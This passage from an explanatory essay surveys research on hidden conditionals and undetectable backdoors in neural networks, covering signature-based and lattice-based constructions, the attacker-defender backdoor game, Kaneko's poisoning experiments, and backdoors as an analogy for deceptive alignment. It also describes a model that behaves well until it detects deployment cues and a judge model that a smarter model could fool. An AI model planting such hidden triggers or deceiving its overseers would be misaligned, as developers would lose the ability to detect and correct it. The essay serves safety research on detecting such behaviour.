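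A newer method from the Alignment Research Center estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a formula for the input distribution and calculate how each layer changes the distribution's averages, correlations and more complex statistics. With about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. For events this rare, plain sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero.

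This comes closest to what someone looking for rare behaviour would want, but the networks had random weights and their inputs were random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, so it can't contain a learned conditional. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe trained networks as an open problem and expect that solving it will probably require access to the training history. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the approach needs a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT.

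Someone also has to specify the bad outcome and a distribution of inputs that includes its trigger. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An estimate based only on text from earlier years would leave out the inputs that trigger the change. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers using a second model to judge whether an output is catastrophic, but acknowledges that a smarter model could fool it. Both the outcome and the distribution are easy to specify for glitch tokens, because the outcome is a failure to repeat a token and the distribution is the vocabulary.

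## What theory proves about undetectable conditionals

Estimates of rare behaviour can fail because today's methods are crude or because no efficient method exists. Cryptographers have proved, under certain standard assumptions, that some conditionals can't be found by any efficient method. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. Trying every n-bit key isn't efficient, because it can take 2ⁿ steps.

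The central results come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make the model approve any application with a slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

Formally, their backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains a model and produces the key, and the other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby one that the model classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives almost the same results on the backdoored model h̃ as on an honestly trained model h:

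|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n sets the level of security, much like the length of a key, and negl(n) eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. In the weaker version of the definition the test can only query the model, while in the stronger version it can also inspect the weights.

### A lock that only one party can open

In a simple first construction, Goldwasser and colleagues divide the input's numbers into n groups and add a small circuit that checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. The input passes if the results match a secret pattern. With 30 groups, about one input in a billion passes by chance. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input pass by changing at most one number per group. But the pattern is in the weights, so anyone who reads them can do the same.

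A digital signature solves this problem. In a signature scheme, a private key produces signatures and a public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly forge a signature with the public key alone. The network needs only the public key. If an input consists of a main part w, a bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ for a signature, the backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

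A tester who found any input on which h̃ and h differ would have forged a signature. So if signatures are secure, no efficient tester who can only query the model can detect the backdoor. Seeing many signed inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. The construction works for any training procedure and requires only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Nobody has proved that they do, although much of modern cryptography depends on them.

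An examiner with the weights may notice the signature check but still can't produce an input that passes it. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* discusses a model that behaves badly only when it receives a solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of the very large number RSA-2048. An examiner could understand this rule and still be unable to trigger the bad behavior. Someone able to edit the network could bypass the check and see what the model does next, but they would have to find the check first.

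### When the examiner has the weights

The stronger result, for examiners with the weights, covers far fewer models. The main example has one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The values gᵢ and bᵢ are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. Adding a half inside the inner brackets reverses a cosine's sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. The attacker chooses a secret vector k, then picks vectors gᵢ that look random but make gᵢ · k always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input therefore reverses every cosine, which reverses the classification.

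Distinguishing these vectors from truly random ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could block this attack by supplying those numbers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive further training.

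*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the idea to many layers. Its networks first multiply the input by a fixed random matrix A, which compresses n numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers can take many forms, as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The secret is a vector z, made only of 1s and −1s, for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the output.

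If A has only one row, finding z means dividing a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. For 3, 5 and 8 this is easy, because 3 + 5 = 8. A long list of random numbers can almost certainly be divided so that the two sums are extremely close, but no known efficient method finds such a division. An attacker avoids the search by choosing z first and then drawing a matrix to fit it.

When m is much smaller than n, the resulting matrix has almost the same distribution as an untampered one, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether someone had tampered with it. The examiner could find a suitable z by trying every possibility, but this wouldn't show tampering, because untampered matrices have such vectors too.

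Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness in the cosine construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's, so the tampering, though undetectable, gives the attacker no exclusive power.

The results for language models are weaker or less practical. Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who has the weights. This technique rewrites programs so that, if two compute the same thing, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. It is far too slow for practical use, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that even the backdoor-free models used for comparison must contain obfuscated programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a construction that builds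 cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient examiner can trigger the hidden behaviour, but the construction doesn't fully hide that something is there.

### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who can't certify a model in advance might still catch a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

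1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1, from some class of functions F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which. The defender can examine the function in full.

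If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence would generally be impossible. Suppose every function in F returns 1 for a single password and 0 for every other input. The attacker chooses an f that accepts only password A and an f* that accepts only password B, then makes A the trigger. The functions differ at A, as the rules require. But whether the defender receives f or f*, the input that comes with it is almost certainly not that function's password, so the defender can only guess.

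When the trigger is random, the attacker must choose f before seeing it. The trigger will almost certainly not be the password of f, so f returns 0 on it and f* must return 1. The only function in F that returns 1 on the trigger is the one with the trigger as its password. The defender therefore wins almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the function returns 1.

For other classes, the result depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which F contains every possible pattern of answers. The one-password class has a VC dimension of 1, because no function in it answers 1 to two inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for large VC dimensions, a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of at most

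max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from F. The defender's strategy uses this connection by learning a fresh function from the suspect function's answers to random inputs. The fresh function then predicts the answer to the suspicious input, and the defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender raises the alarm.

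Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the two functions differ on one input in a million. With samples of about 200,000 inputs, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer, and voting among the relearned copies corrects for the samples that do. By the bounds in the proof, the defender wins about 99.98% of the time. A rarer conditional is easier to catch in this game because the relearned copies are less likely to include it, but it is harder for an examiner to find by searching for the trigger.

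This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defence. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Their attacker starts with a circuit that computes random-looking answers from a secret key. The attacker then removes the information about one input from the key, inserts the wrong answer for that input, and obfuscates the result. This impossibility result is worst-case, so it doesn't imply that typical trained networks are equally hard to defend.

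A conditional can avoid causing unusual activity inside a network even without cryptography. Christiano and colleagues describe Thomas Read's example of a formula built from simple AND and OR gates. It computes "the last two bits are both 1", except that it also outputs 1 when every bit but the last is 1. With 30 bits, the exception affects about one input in a billion. Yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that looks for unusual combinations at single gates would not detect the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form reveals the exception.

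### Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. Such a system would act like a fully cooperative one on almost all training inputs, but differently when it found clues that training was over. These clues correspond to the backdoor's trigger. Ordinary training takes the attacker's place in this comparison, although nobody intends the result.

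The analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment is weakest where the trigger is random. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center explains that a deceptive system's trigger would depend on its own careful reasoning about its situation. Relearning the function several times and taking a vote among the copies could also fail, because if ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, it could do so again. The copies might then all agree on the bad answer, and the vote would not detect it.

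However, developers can observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game can't. In the circuit example, a defender with the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that a record of training might play a similar role, but nobody has yet shown how to extract the equivalent of a key from such a record.

### Could ordinary training produce one?

In every construction described so far, someone deliberately chooses the weights, the random numbers or the function. Gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, is unlikely to produce a working signature check by itself. A partly built check that accepts no valid signatures gives no better results than no check, so the training signal does not favour the first steps.

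Researchers have studied this difficulty with parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in a hidden selection are 1, and 0 otherwise. A guess that gets the selection wrong by one bit agrees with the true function on exactly half of all inputs, no better than chance. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient depends less on the true function as the number of unrelated candidates grows. For 30 bits there are over a billion parities, so the gradient contains almost no information about which one is right.

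*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent can overcome this obstacle and learn parities if it uses small enough batches of examples and starts from the right weights. Those weights don't depend on which parity is correct, but someone has to design them carefully, so the result gives little reason to expect ordinary training to learn parities.

More recent work links this difficulty to backdoors planted through training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only by labelling examples as triggers or non-triggers. If training teaches the model the rule behind those labels, an examiner with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that no efficient method can learn from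 examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023, and the trigger rule was

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

with secret weights w. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the rule depended on a single position in the list. In the hard version, all the weights were random. The table gives the range across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers, where 0.5 is chance.

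| Secret rule | Backdoored model on its training examples | Backdoored model on new examples | Examiner's model on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| All positions | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Models trained on the hard rule memorised many of their examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones. This supports the doubt about gradient descent, although a failure in one kind of training can't prove that every kind would fail.

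Kaneko's theorem concerns planted backdoors and an examiner who already has examples of triggers. The same reasoning suggests that conditionals learned from ordinary data aren't cryptographic either, because learning them again would be no harder than learning them the first time. But this would do little to help a developer who doesn't know what behaviour to look for and has no triggers to label. Repeating the training might produce a second model with the same hidden conditional.

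Some inputs can also be impossible to find even though the network has learned no rule about them. Bogdanov and colleagues' result implies that, if the lattice assumptions hold, even honest networks of their type have pairs of different inputs that produce almost identical outputs, and no efficient search can find these pairs. The pairs come from the random first layer, and nobody plants them. This is the closest known case to an accidental conditional of the strongest kind, but the proof needs a first layer that training never changes, whereas training a language model normally changes its embeddings. Producing almost identical outputs for two inputs is also very different from a distinct behaviour such as writing insecure code.

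People who worry about hidden conditionals can reply that a conditional doesn't have to be cryptographic to escape notice. ARC considers it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers understand little about how most networks work internally. A network could easily learn a trigger that combines several ordinary conditions from examples, but finding that trigger without the examples could take an examiner a lot of work.

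Another of Kaneko's experiments gives some support to this reply. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. An examiner without labelled examples used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then checked how the backdoored model responded to them. This recovered the rule for up to eight strings. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples, although examiners given correct labels could still recover the rule. Finding triggers was the difficult part, and it became harder as the number of strings grew, even though the rule involved no cryptography.

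### Where glitch tokens fit

Glitch tokens are not undetectable in this strongest sense, because many leave a trace in the embeddings and an examiner can test every token in the vocabulary anyway. In the constructions designed to hide a conditional from examiners who have the weights, the attacker makes the altered numbers look like those honest training would have produced.

Glitch tokens are not evidence against undetectable conditionals either. If someone added a conditional of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe to a model, searches of its embeddings would find the same glitch tokens as before and would not reveal the conditional.
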